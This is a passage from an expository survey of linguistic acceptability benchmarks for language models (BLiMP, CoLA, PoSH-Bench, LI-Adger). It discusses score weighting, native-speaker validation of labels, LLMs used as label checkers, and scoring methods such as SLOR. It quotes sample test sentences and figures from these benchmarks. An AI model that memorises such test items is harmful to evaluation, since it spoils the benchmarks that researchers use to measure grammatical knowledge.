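| Ellipsis | 2 | which words a speaker can leave out of a noun phrase | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several. / … one museum … several big. |
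| Filler-gap | 7 | whether a question word corresponds to an empty position | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. |
| Irregular forms | 2 | irregular past tenses and participles | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. |
| Island effects | 8 | where that empty position cannot be | Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure? / Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory? |
| Polarity items | 7 | where words like "ever" can appear | Only / Even Bill would ever complain. |
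| Quantifiers | 4 | where phrases like "at most" and "all" can appear | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | whether the verb matches its subject in number | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. |

All seven binding paradigms test Chomsky's Principle A. A reflexive pronoun must refer to something nearby, usually in its own clause, so "himself" in "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" cannot refer to Carlos. The noun it refers to must also be in the right structural position. In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed herself", Alice is the nearest noun and matches the pronoun, but the name is inside a relative clause describing the actresses. The reflexive can refer only to the subject, "a lot of actresses", which stands in the structural relation to it that syntacticians call c-command.

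The island paradigms cover six kinds of island. One is the adjunct, an optional phrase such as "before kissing Judy". The question "Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?" is acceptable and asks whom Colleen has aggravated. "Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing?" asks whom Colleen is going to kiss. A listener can work out what this question means, but it is unacceptable in English because "who" would have to come from inside the adjunct.

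Control and raising predicates look alike because both come before an infinitive. "Bound" is a raising predicate and doesn't restrict its subject, so the empty word "there" can be its subject, as in "There was bound to be a fish escaping." "Unable" is a control predicate and needs a subject that could have or lack an ability. "There was unable to be a fish escaping" is therefore unacceptable, because "there" refers to nothing. Other paradigms in this group involve adjectives like "exciting", and contrast the acceptable "Rachel was apt to talk to Alicia" with the unacceptable "Rachel was exciting to talk to Alicia".

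Polarity items are the least varied of the four. The BLiMP paper mentions two, "any" and "ever", but its example pairs for all seven paradigms contain "ever" and none contains "any". The evidence is stronger for two of the paradigms. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a rule that always picks the sentence without "ever", and it got all 2,000 pairs right, so every unacceptable sentence in them contains the word. BLiMP therefore appears to use one polarity item and vary what comes before it, such as "only", "not" or a question. A high score shows that a model is sensitive to where "ever" can appear, but not that it knows the same about "any" or "yet". CoLA covers "any" better, since two of its sources, with 272 sentences between them, are articles about the word. One of their unacceptable examples is "Usually, any lion is majestic."

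### How the number of paradigms weights the average

A model's overall score on BLiMP is its pair accuracy on the whole benchmark. Every paradigm has the same number of pairs, so a phenomenon counts in proportion to its number of paradigms. If a phenomenon has n paradigms and the model's accuracy on it is a, then

overall accuracy = (n₁ × a₁ + n₂ × a₂ + … + n₁₂ × a₁₂) ÷ 67

The three kinds of agreement together have 16 paradigms and make up 24% of the score. Island effects have 8 paradigms and make up 11.9%, while ellipsis has 2 and makes up 3.0%. A ten-point improvement on islands therefore raises a model's overall score by 1.2 points, while the same improvement on ellipsis raises it by 0.3.

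These weights reflect the templates more than the importance of each phenomenon. Determiner-noun agreement has eight paradigms because the designers made three two-way choices: whether the noun is regular or irregular, whether an adjective comes before it, and whether the noun or the determiner changes. Ellipsis has only two because few of its contrasts fit into sentences of equal length.

The weighting can change how models compare. Warstadt and colleagues report overall scores of 61.2% for their 5-gram model and 69.8% for an LSTM. Weighting their twelve phenomena equally gives about 59.7% and 72.0%, so the gap grows from about 9 points to about 12. GPT-2's score changes less, from 81.5% to 82.8%.

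The average for a single phenomenon can be misleading too. The LSTM got 73.9% on filler-gap dependencies, which sounds like partial knowledge. Two of the seven paradigms in that average use long sentences to test the choice between "that" and a question word:

- "Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana" is acceptable, and replacing the first "that" with "who" makes it unacceptable. The LSTM got 97% of such pairs right.
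- "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore" is acceptable, and replacing "what" with "that" makes it unacceptable. The LSTM got 14% right.

A model that always gave the higher score to the sentence with "that" would get 100% on the first paradigm and 0% on the second, and the LSTM's results are close to this. It seems to favor "that" whether or not the sentence has a gap. The designers call filler-gap a cautionary example and advise considering several paradigms before concluding that a model has learned a grammatical concept.

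### What each format leaves out

Neither format can easily test rules about what a sentence can mean, such as Principles B and C, the companions to Principle A. Principle B prevents an ordinary pronoun from referring to something too close, so "Lori helped her" cannot mean that Lori helped herself. Principle C prevents a name from referring to the same person as a pronoun in a higher position, so in "She said that Lori left", "she" cannot be Lori. Both sentences are acceptable when the pronoun refers to someone else. BLiMP omits these principles because it has no way to mark which words refer to the same person. CoLA leaves out examples of unavailable meanings for much the same reason.

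Acceptability tests miss some basic knowledge of syntax. In "Bo is easy to please", somebody else pleases Bo, while in "Bo is eager to please", Bo does the pleasing. Any native speaker knows this, but both sentences are acceptable, so neither a yes-or-no label nor a forced choice between them can capture the difference. Warstadt and colleagues accept that CoLA cannot show whether a model understands the distinction.

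BLiMP requires both sentences in a pair to be the same length, which rules out other contrasts that CoLA can include. Ellipsis is the clearest case. CoLA has 148 sentences from a paper on sluicing ("Someone called, but I don't know who") and 94 from a paper on gapping ("Mary ordered tea and John coffee"), but BLiMP has no paradigm for either. CoLA also takes 492 sentences from two papers on comparatives, including one on sentences like "The more you read, the more you learn", and BLiMP has no equivalent. Contrasts that depend on adding a word, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" against "Betsy buttered at the toast", can appear in CoLA but not in BLiMP.

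CoLA's breadth helps little in studying a single construction. The papers on sluicing and gapping are both in its out-of-domain part, so a classifier gets no training examples from them. Their sentences are also split between the development and test sets, with around a hundred or fewer in each. That is enough to affect an overall score, but too few to measure knowledge of several different rules about ellipsis.

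### Simple baselines and a more varied alternative

Coverage also depends on how varied the sentences within each paradigm are, which is why Vázquez Martínez and colleagues objected to BLiMP's templates. Besides comparing their two 5-gram models with BabyBERTa, which had learned from about 5 million words of speech to children, they wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that looks only at the words and their order. They repeated the tests on Zorro, a benchmark of 23 paradigms that Huebner and colleagues built in BLiMP's style but with words that young children know. The average accuracies were:

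| | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| 5-gram model of words | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 84.4% | 94.0% |

The 5-gram models matched BabyBERTa only on some paradigms. On average they scored clearly lower, and on BLiMP the word model did no better than chance. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also report 68.3% on BLiMP if a pair counts as correct when either 5-gram model gets it right. They acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models guessing independently would average 75% by the same method.

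BabyBERTa is also an easy model to match. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, a later small model, reached 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. The 5-gram results are therefore better evidence about BabyBERTa than about small neural models in general.

The hand-written rules are better evidence against the templates. They include "choose the shorter sentence" and "choose the sentence that starts with 'only'", and 14 of them got every pair in their BLiMP paradigm right, so a model could succeed on many individual paradigms without knowing any syntax. But the researchers could look at each paradigm before writing its rule, whereas a language model must handle all 67 without being told which rule to apply. In the filler-gap paradigms that contrast "that" with a question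 word, the rule is to avoid the question word when the sentence has no gap and to choose it when there is one. A model that always avoided the question word, or always chose it, would fail the paradigms that require the opposite, as the LSTM did. Shortcuts are therefore a serious problem for a score on one paradigm, but less so for a set of paradigms that require opposite choices.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger as an alternative, a collection based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook. It has 519 sentence types, each in eight versions with different words. The sentence types illustrate 255 contrasts, nearly four times the number of paradigms in BLiMP. Native speakers rated the sentences on a numerical scale, so researchers can compare sentences across pairs as well as within them.

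The researchers sorted the collection into 2,391 pairs and scored several models on them. All the models were further from human performance than they were on BLiMP. A trigram model, which uses only runs of three words, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were corrected with SLOR. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, adjusts a sentence's log-probability for its length and the frequency of its words. However, the trigram model was trained on 100 million words, so the comparison does not hold the amount of training data constant.

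A further test measured how much judgments varied among the eight versions of a sentence type. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the most consistent neural model's scores varied by 0.451. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do not judge sentences as people do. The measure is hard to interpret, though, because the trigram model came closest to people, at 0.331, when scored by its uncorrected log-probabilities, and it clearly does not have the most human-like grammar.

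LI-Adger has drawbacks as a replacement for BLiMP. It is much smaller and does not label its sentences by phenomenon, so researchers cannot easily see which areas of grammar a model gets wrong. Some of its contrasts are also doubtful. For example, speakers gave "Sarah accurately counted the change", which the collection marks as unacceptable, almost exactly the same rating as "Sarah counted the change accurately".

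A more general objection is that loosely matched pairs mix grammar with meaning. Hu and colleagues' defence of minimal pairs requires both sentences to convey the same message. "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win", from LI-Adger, meet this condition well enough, but the pair about falling apples and an emerging submarine, which Hu and colleagues found among the *Linguistic Inquiry* examples, does not. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say that LI-Adger's pairs use matching words, which reduces the problem. Still, a collection with many different constructions is harder to control than one built from templates.

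### What PoSH-Bench adds

Neither BLiMP nor a more varied set of published examples is aimed at the constructions that matter most in debates about how children learn grammar. Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out certain rules and must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar. This argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, concerns constructions that children rarely hear. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoSH-Bench to test four of them. Each of its nine subcategories has 500 pairs, which the researchers generated from templates and checked by hand. Of the four phenomena, islands and binding are also in BLiMP, but yes-or-no questions and "wanna" are not.

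To turn "The man who the boy did see will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A child might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which works for simple statements such as "The man will leave". In this sentence the first auxiliary is "did", and moving it gives the wrong result:

- Acceptable: "Will the man who the boy did see leave?"
- Unacceptable: "Did the man who the boy see will leave?"

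Only about 0.2% of the child-oriented text that Yang and colleagues collected could show a learner which rule is right. The two questions contain the same words in a different order, so they would have met BLiMP's requirements, but its designers did not choose this contrast.

Whether "want to" can contract to "wanna" depends on where the question word comes from. "Who do you want to kiss?" can become "Who do you wanna kiss?", but "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?", because "who" is the subject of "laugh". Yang and colleagues test this by comparing "When do you wanna laugh?" with "Who do you wanna laugh?". They avoided contrasting "want to" with "wanna" because "want to" is far more frequent, which would favour the acceptable sentence whether or not the model had learned the rule. Using "wanna" in both sentences controls for its frequency, but the two questions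 differ in meaning. A model might also assign the "when" question a higher probability simply because "laugh" doesn't take an object.

PoSH-Bench is otherwise narrower than BLiMP. It leaves out control and raising, for instance, which children usually learn after the age of five. Like BLiMP, it does not test Principle C. Its designers decided that such a test would require the model to work out which expressions refer to the same person across sentences. The two benchmarks' scores are not interchangeable even where they overlap. The models that Yang and colleagues trained scored higher on islands in PoSH-Bench than in BLiMP, but lower on binding, probably because the templates and vocabulary differ.

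With so few phenomena, the weighting matters even more than in BLiMP. GPT-2 averages 73.7% if the four phenomena count equally and 80.0% if the nine subcategories do. Most of the difference comes from "wanna", on which it scored only 43.6%, because "wanna" is one of the four phenomena but only one of the nine subcategories.

When asked directly to choose the grammatical sentence, GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in every subcategory, so the benchmark is mainly useful for models with much less training. A transformer trained on only 100 million words of mostly simple text and speech scored 81.5% on islands and 73.1% on binding. On yes-or-no questions it scored 51.9%, no better than guessing and slightly worse than the 57.5% of a 5-gram model trained on the same text.

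## Checking the labels against native speakers

CoLA's labels come from the linguists who published the sentences, and BLiMP's come from the templates that generated the pairs. Neither set of labels records the judgments of a group of native speakers, so the CoLA and BLiMP papers also report how people judged a sample from each dataset.

For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues gave 200 sentences from the development sets to five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, who judged each sentence on its own as acceptable or unacceptable. On average, a student agreed with 86.1% of CoLA's labels, with an MCC (the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels) of 0.697. The students' majority verdict matched CoLA's label on 87% of the sentences.

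Scanning errors explain a small part of this disagreement. The designers extracted examples from PDFs using character-recognition software, which sometimes garbled a sentence or dropped the linguist's asterisk. They estimate that such errors affect 1–2% of CoLA, and they attribute the other eleven points to missing context and dialect. A linguist's article usually explains the point of an example, but the students saw only the sentence. Some students may also speak a different variety of English from the author. The designers do not say how much context and dialect each contribute.

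Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because a majority vote cancels out most careless mistakes. If five people each agree with the labels 86.1% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict should match about 98% of the labels. The students' majority verdict matched only 87%. (A table in the CoLA paper gives 87% for the in-domain half and 91% for the out-of-domain half, which would average 89%, still far below 98%.) The students must often have objected to the same labels. They also agreed with their own majority on 93% of the sentences, although this figure is slightly inflated because each student's own vote counted toward the majority.

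### The check on BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues checked BLiMP's labels with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only workers in the United States who described themselves as native speakers of English. About 20 workers judged each of five pairs from every paradigm, giving roughly 6,700 judgments. Workers had to choose one sentence from each pair, a forced choice like the one used to test the language models. Individual workers chose the sentence labeled acceptable 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it in 96.4% of the pairs.

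These two figures show that the workers' disagreements were not random slips. Suppose that each of 20 workers has an 11.4% chance of choosing the wrong sentence, whatever the pair and whatever the others choose. The intended sentence fails to win a majority only if at least ten of them choose wrongly:

P(no majority) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.114ᵏ × 0.886²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20, ≈ 0.00002

If disagreement were spread evenly across pairs, the intended sentence would fail to win a majority in about one pair in 43,000. The designers tested only about 335 pairs, and it failed in about 12 of them (3.6%). Disagreement must therefore be concentrated in particular pairs.

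Individual agreement varied widely between paradigms. It was 99% on pairs like "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", but only 61% on the paradigm that contrasts "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" with "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". Both sentences are hard to understand, and a worker who guesses will be right half the time. Agreement was also low, at 73%, on another island paradigm, which contrasts "What could Alan discover he has run around?" with "What could Alan discover who has run around?"

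The designers kept a paradigm only if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four of its five tested pairs. They left the two paradigms that failed out of BLiMP. This rule catches badly flawed templates, but five pairs out of 1,000 are too few to catch milder problems reliably. If most people would reject the labels of a fifth of a paradigm's pairs, the paradigm would fail only 26% of the time on a random five. If most people would reject half of the labels, it would fail 81% of the time.

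GPT-2's score of 81.5% is 7 points below the individual workers' score but 15 points below the majority's. Warstadt and colleagues use the individual figure, which they call conservative. The majority figure is arguably the fairer target, because a model's probabilities do not vary from one sitting to the next as a tired worker's choices do.

### Why the two agreement rates are not comparable

The individual rates for CoLA (86.1%) and BLiMP (88.6%) are similar, but they come from tasks of different difficulty. For CoLA, people judged single sentences, so they had to decide how good a sentence must be to count as acceptable. BLiMP used a forced choice, where people only need to notice which of two sentences is better, even if both seem poor or both seem fine. A footnote in the CoLA paper credits a reviewer with the point that forced choice is more constrained and arguably easier.

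A standard model from the psychology of perception gives an idea of the size of the difference. Suppose that a reader's impression of a sentence varies randomly along a normal curve, and that acceptable sentences seem better than unacceptable ones by d standard deviations on average. Let Φ(x) be the share of a normal curve that lies below x. If the reader accepts every sentence above the midpoint between the two averages, then

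- accuracy on single sentences = Φ(d/2)
- accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)

A reader who gets 86.1% of single sentences right has a d of about 2.17 and would get about 94% of pairs right. By this measure, BLiMP's 88.6% is weaker than CoLA's 86.1%. The comparison is rough because BLiMP's judges were crowd workers, CoLA's were trained in linguistics, and the sentences were different.

The rates also have different baselines. Guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, while accepting every sentence scores about 70% on CoLA. BLiMP's designers could drop paradigms if people disagreed with the labels, whereas CoLA's designers used their check only to measure agreement and did not change the labels.

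### How reliable linguists' judgments are

CoLA takes its labels from linguists, so its quality depends partly on whether linguists are good judges of their own examples, a question already in dispute before CoLA existed. In *Weak Quantitative Standards in Linguistics Research*, Gibson and Fedorenko (2010) argued against trusting the judgments of a researcher and a few colleagues, because people who know what a theory predicts may come to hear the predicted contrast. Their examples of questionable judgments include one from Gibson's own doctoral thesis. A longer paper, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), adds that linguists typically rely on one judge and one example sentence, and that the sentences a person has just read can affect the next judgment.

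A few faulty examples cannot show how common such examples are. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) therefore drew 150 contrasts at random from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. Each contrast paired a sentence that the article's author had marked as bad with a better one. The researchers wrote more versions with different words, to make eight pairs per contrast, and recruited 936 people online. A third chose the better sentence in each pair, and the rest rated single sentences on one of two kinds of numerical scale. One contrast was a duplicate, which left 149.

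In the forced-choice task, people significantly preferred the same sentence as the linguist in 141 of the 149 contrasts (95%) and the other sentence in four. Agreement was lower in the rating tasks, between 85% and 89% under the same kind of statistical analysis, which Sprouse and colleagues attribute to the lower sensitivity of ratings. They caution that when linguists and the public disagree, the comparison cannot show which side is right, since linguists may be biased by theory and untrained people may be put off by an implausible meaning or a rare word. The result also covers only ordinary acceptability judgments, which make up about 48% of the English data in the journal.

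In *SNAP Judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues, including Gibson, repeated the exercise with 100 new contrasts from the same volumes. The average ratings favoured the linguist's choice in all 100, but the difference was small in 19 of them and close to zero in seven of those. The team also rejected the idea that a 5% error rate is tolerable. The average paper in the sample contained 33 English examples, so at that rate it would contain 1.64 wrong judgments, and readers could not tell which ones they were.

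Both studies tested whether linguists order two sentences correctly, which is what a minimal-pair benchmark relies on. CoLA relies on the linguist's judgment of each sentence being correct by itself. Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, point out that agreement on pairs is a weak test of this, because people can disagree a great deal with a linguist about two sentences and still put them in the same order. They had 111 people rate 50 starred and 50 unstarred sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, presented without their counterparts, on a scale from 1 to 7. Twenty of the 100 had an average rating on the wrong side of the midpoint, or 15 after correcting for how individuals used the scale. Published judgments are therefore considerably more reliable for ranking sentences than for classifying a single sentence as acceptable or unacceptable.

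Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, extended this to 1,000 sentences, and half of them came from CoLA itself. Native speakers of American English rated the sentences, with an average of more than 30 ratings per sentence. Juzek treats the published labels as judgments of grammaticality, on the grounds that linguists try to discount memory limits and the like, and treats the ratings as measures of acceptability. After division of the ratings at the midpoint, the two matched for 83.3% of the sentences:

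| Sentences | Share on which label and rating matched |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 83.3% |
| From CoLA | 85.8% |
| From *Linguistic Inquiry* | 80.8% |
| Labelled grammatical | 89.3% |
| Labelled ungrammatical | 69.6% |

The figure for the CoLA sentences is very close to the five PhD students' figure, even though Juzek used different judges, more sentences and a different task, so the students were probably not an unusual group. The last two rows are more worrying for CoLA. Speakers rated nearly a third of the supposedly ungrammatical sentences above the midpoint. They gave "John perfectly rolled the ball", which its source marks as ungrammatical, an average of 6.22 out of 7. Because unacceptable sentences are the minority in CoLA, doubtful labels among them have a large effect on the MCC. The figures for the whole dataset imply an MCC of only about 0.60 between the published labels and the speakers'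 verdicts.

Some mismatches reflect where the scale was divided rather than a linguist's mistake, since the midpoint is an arbitrary cutoff. The average rating fell between 2.5 and 5.5 for 42.6% of the sentences, and a slightly different cutoff would change the verdict on many of these. Juzek also trained BERT to predict each kind of label from the sentences. It scored 83% when trained on the speakers' verdicts, but only 70% when trained on the published labels, where it labeled all 150 test sentences acceptable. With so few sentences this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the published labels partly reflecting decisions that are hard to infer from the sentence alone.

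### Language models as label checkers

Human judges cost money and are hard to find for some languages, so benchmark builders have a reason to use large language models (LLMs) to check the labels instead. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested three LLMs (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) on 348 English pairs from BLiMP's human check and 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a similar benchmark for Quebec French with 12 judges per pair. They counted a pair as rejected if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which gave 19 rejected pairs in English and 112 in French.

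They preregistered the study's measures and criteria. They locked the plan for the first phase before any LLM had judged a pair, and the plan for the second before they scored any language model on the benchmarks.

In the first phase, each LLM checked the pairs in two ways. It chose the better sentence of each pair and, in a separate run, rated each sentence in isolation from 1 to 5. It flagged a pair if it chose the wrong sentence or did not rate the intended one higher. For comparison, Tang and Qu formed panels of one, three or five of the human judges and measured both the panels and the LLMs against the remaining judges.

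| Checker | Agreement with the remaining judges' majority (English) | Rejected pairs caught (English) | Rejected pairs caught (French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 50% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 49% |
| LLMs, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 38–46% |
| LLMs, ratings | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 68–75% |

In English forced choice, the LLMs agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet they missed at least four-fifths of the rejected pairs, which a check is supposed to find. Both results are possible because rejected pairs are rare. A checker that approved every English pair would agree with the majority about 95% of the time and find none of the rejected pairs. In one pair that the LLMs missed, half of the judges preferred "James is apt to flee from" to the intended "James is pleasant to flee from", and no LLM flagged it by either method. With ratings,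 the LLMs caught more of the rejected pairs, but they also wrongly flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of the judges supported.

The English evidence is limited, however. It includes only 19 rejected pairs, so catching one more changes the detection rate by about five percentage points. Tang and Qu's plan required the best LLM checker to do clearly worse than a panel of three people on a score that combines pairs caught with false alarms. The checker scored lower, at 0.254 against 0.331, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they recorded the outcome as a weak pass. They had excluded the French pairs from this verdict because the French judges disagreed with one another too much.

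In the second phase, Tang and Qu tested whether removing the pairs that LLMs wrongly flag raises language models' scores. They scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs that people supported, and filtered those pairs using ratings from Gemini, the best English checker in the first phase. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points on average, while deleting the same number of random pairs changed nothing. A benchmark builder who trusted the filter would therefore discard valid pairs that models tend to fail.

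One French pair shows how this can happen. Its sentences differ only in whether "copinages" or the English loanword "plugs" took up half of a broadcast. Although 92% of the judges chose "copinages", six of the seven LLM checks (three forced-choice, three by rating and one majority vote) flagged the pair, and eight of the ten models gave "plugs" the higher probability. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the models under test learned from similar text and so share preferences that native speakers lack, but their data show only that the two kinds of error coincide.

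Part of the gap would appear with any checker, because pairs that people disagree on are also hard for models. The models' accuracy was 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a single human judge and 21.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a panel of three. Gemini's ratings are therefore no worse than the panel in this respect. The LLMs' forced choices are worse, with gaps of 27 to 30 points, although GPT-6 Luna's difference from the panel could be due to chance.

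Most of the 18.9-point gap also comes from French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs that people supported. In English alone, the gap was 15.7 points, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 28.9. Filtering by LLM raised French scores 3.4 points more than filtering by the human judges did, but the two filters gave the same average in English. A replication on BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark, used the same filter, models and criteria and found a gap of 13.4 points. Filtering raised scores there by 1.6 points more than random deletion did, and the LLM and human filters again produced almost equal scores. In the English and French data, filtering hardly changed how the ten models ranked, so the damage is mainly to absolute scores.

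Tang and Qu recommend that builders send the pairs an LLM flags to human judges instead of deleting them. This saves labour but misses pairs that people would reject and the LLM approves, so a few people also have to judge unflagged pairs. Mahowald and colleagues calculate that if seven people each judge a different pair illustrating the same contrast, and all seven prefer the intended sentence, a full experiment would probably find at least 75% agreement, and 93% on average. A benchmark of BLiMP's size would need 469 such judgments, about a fourteenth of the number BLiMP's designers collected.

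## Scoring a model on single sentences

CoLA requires a yes-or-no judgment on each sentence, but a language model outputs probabilities. Researchers can train a classifier on labeled sentences, choose a cutoff on the sentence's probability, or ask the model in plain English whether the sentence is acceptable. The result then depends on the labels, the cutoff or the model's ability to answer questions, as well as on its knowledge of grammar.

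### Training a classifier on CoLA

To build their best 2018 classifier, Warstadt and colleagues started with an LSTM language model trained on the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. They fed its internal states into an encoder, a second network that turns a sentence of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. They trained the encoder to tell real sentences from fake ones. The language model generated some of the fakes, such as "either excessive tenure does not threaten a value to death", and the others were real sentences with some of the words shuffled. They then froze the encoder and used CoLA's labels to train a small classifier that predicts from the list of numbers whether a sentence is acceptable.

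The table compares this classifier with simpler methods from the same paper.

| Method | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that ignores word order, trained on CoLA | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| LSTM language model with a cutoff on its scores | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Encoder and classifier trained on real and fake sentences only | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Encoder and classifier trained on CoLA only | 0.278 | 0.155 |
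| Encoder trained on real and fake sentences, classifier on CoLA | 0.341 | 0.281 |

The classifier that ignores word order scored close to zero, so the others must have been using word order. But even the best classifier scored far below the five PhD students, whose MCC averaged 0.697. It judged 77.2% of the in-domain sentences correctly, which is not much better than the roughly 71% it would have got by accepting every sentence.

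These classifiers typically did worse on sentences from publications they had not trained on. In the worst case, the MCC of a version with a different set of word representations fell from 0.300 in-domain to 0.135 out-of-domain. The six held-out publications might simply have been hard, so Warstadt and colleagues also tried five other random divisions of the 23 sources. The average MCC fell out-of-domain in four of them, once from 0.357 to 0.195, and rose slightly in the fifth, from 0.243 to 0.267. A CoLA score therefore depends partly on how closely the test publications resemble the training publications.

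Larger models trained on much more text soon did far better. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported an MCC of 0.605 for the larger of its two models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.716 for the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Both figures are for the in-domain and out-of-domain test sets combined.

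T5's score is about the same as that of the PhD students' majority verdict, which scored 0.713 on a different sample of CoLA. Higher scores are hard to interpret. A classifier that matches the published labels better than native speakers do has probably learned something besides the speakers' sense of what is acceptable, such as regularities in how linguists construct and mark their examples.

The scores are also not a fair comparison of learning methods, because the models learned from different amounts of text. Warstadt and colleagues deliberately limited their encoders to 100–200 million words, within a factor of ten of what a person hears while learning a language. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion.

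### Whether the training teaches the grammar

BLiMP's designers objected that such training obscures what the model already knew. CoLA's designers had partly answered this by retraining their best classifier on random samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sentences and comparing the results with those from the full training set. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sentences, and as few as 300 were enough for the classifier to learn much of what it learned from the full set. They concluded that the training was mainly teaching the classifier to use grammatical knowledge the encoder already had.

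About 30% of CoLA's sentences are unacceptable, so a sample of 300 would contain about 90 of them, spread over dozens of constructions. Many of the rules in the test set would be violated at most once in such a sample, so a classifier trained on it could hardly learn them.

The learning curve does not fully answer the objection. If performance rises with the logarithm of the sample size, going from 300 sentences to 3,000 helps about as much as going from 30 to 300. The designers thought that ten times more data might improve their classifiers significantly, so the labels were evidently still contributing something. The encoder had also been trained extensively to separate well-formed sentences from damaged ones before it was given any CoLA sentences.

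The result is also specific to a frozen encoder. Researchers normally fine-tune BERT or T5 on CoLA, which means they adjust all of the model's weights. Training on the labels can then change what the model represents much more than it could with a frozen encoder. The 2018 learning curve therefore can't show that BERT's score of 0.605 reflects knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

A cleaner approach is to leave the language model unchanged and train the classifier on something other than linguists' examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell the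 originals from the damaged copies using only the state at the last token. They used the same artificial data to decide which layer to read.

They then tested the probes on CoLA without further training. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.74 and 0.82. CoLA's errors seldom look like randomly inserted or deleted words, so the probes can't have learned most of the relevant rules from the damaged sentences. This result suggests more strongly than the learning curve does that the models represented something about acceptability before anyone trained a classifier.

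AUC can be roughly converted to MCC by assuming that the scores of acceptable and unacceptable sentences follow two normal curves of equal width, with the cutoff halfway between their averages. With CoLA's proportion of acceptable sentences, an AUC of 0.82 then corresponds to an MCC of about 0.45, well above the 2018 classifiers' scores and well below fine-tuned BERT's. Some of BERT's advantage may come from being trained on CoLA's labels, but the models and their training differ in too many ways to tell how much.

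### Turning a probability into a verdict

Training a classifier would be unnecessary if a sentence's probability could be compared with a cutoff. Raw probability won't do, because only finitely many sentences can exceed any given cutoff. Lau and colleagues therefore consider scores that correct for features of a sentence that affect its probability but not its acceptability. The simplest is the average log-probability per word:

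mean log-probability = log P(s) ÷ |s|

Here |s| is the number of words in the sentence s. The average does not keep falling as sentences get longer, so an unlimited number of sentences can exceed a cutoff. But rare words still lower the score, so a sentence about a yak scores lower than the same sentence about a cat.

To correct for rare words as well, Lau and colleagues used SLOR. According to Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Pauls and Klein had introduced it in 2012 for another task. It compares the model's probability with the sentence's unigram probability, which is what the probability would be if someone drew each word at random according to its overall frequency:

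log P_u(s) = log P_u(w₁) + … + log P_u(wₙ)

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log P_u(s)] ÷ |s|

For a causal language model, log P(s) is also a sum with one term for each word, so the two sums can be combined word by word:

SLOR(s) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ÷ P_u(wᵢ)]

Each term measures how much the preceding words raise or lower the next word's probability relative to its overall frequency. If "cat" is a thousand times as common as "yak" and the model also gives it a thousand times the probability after "I saw a", the differences cancel, and "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" get the same score.

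Take a grammatical sentence with rare words and an ungrammatical one with common words, both six words long:

| | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −40 | −30 |
| Unigram log-probability | −52 | −33 |
| Mean log-probability | −6.7 | −5.0 |
| SLOR | (−40 + 52) ÷ 6 = 2.0 | (−30 + 33) ÷ 6 = 0.5 |

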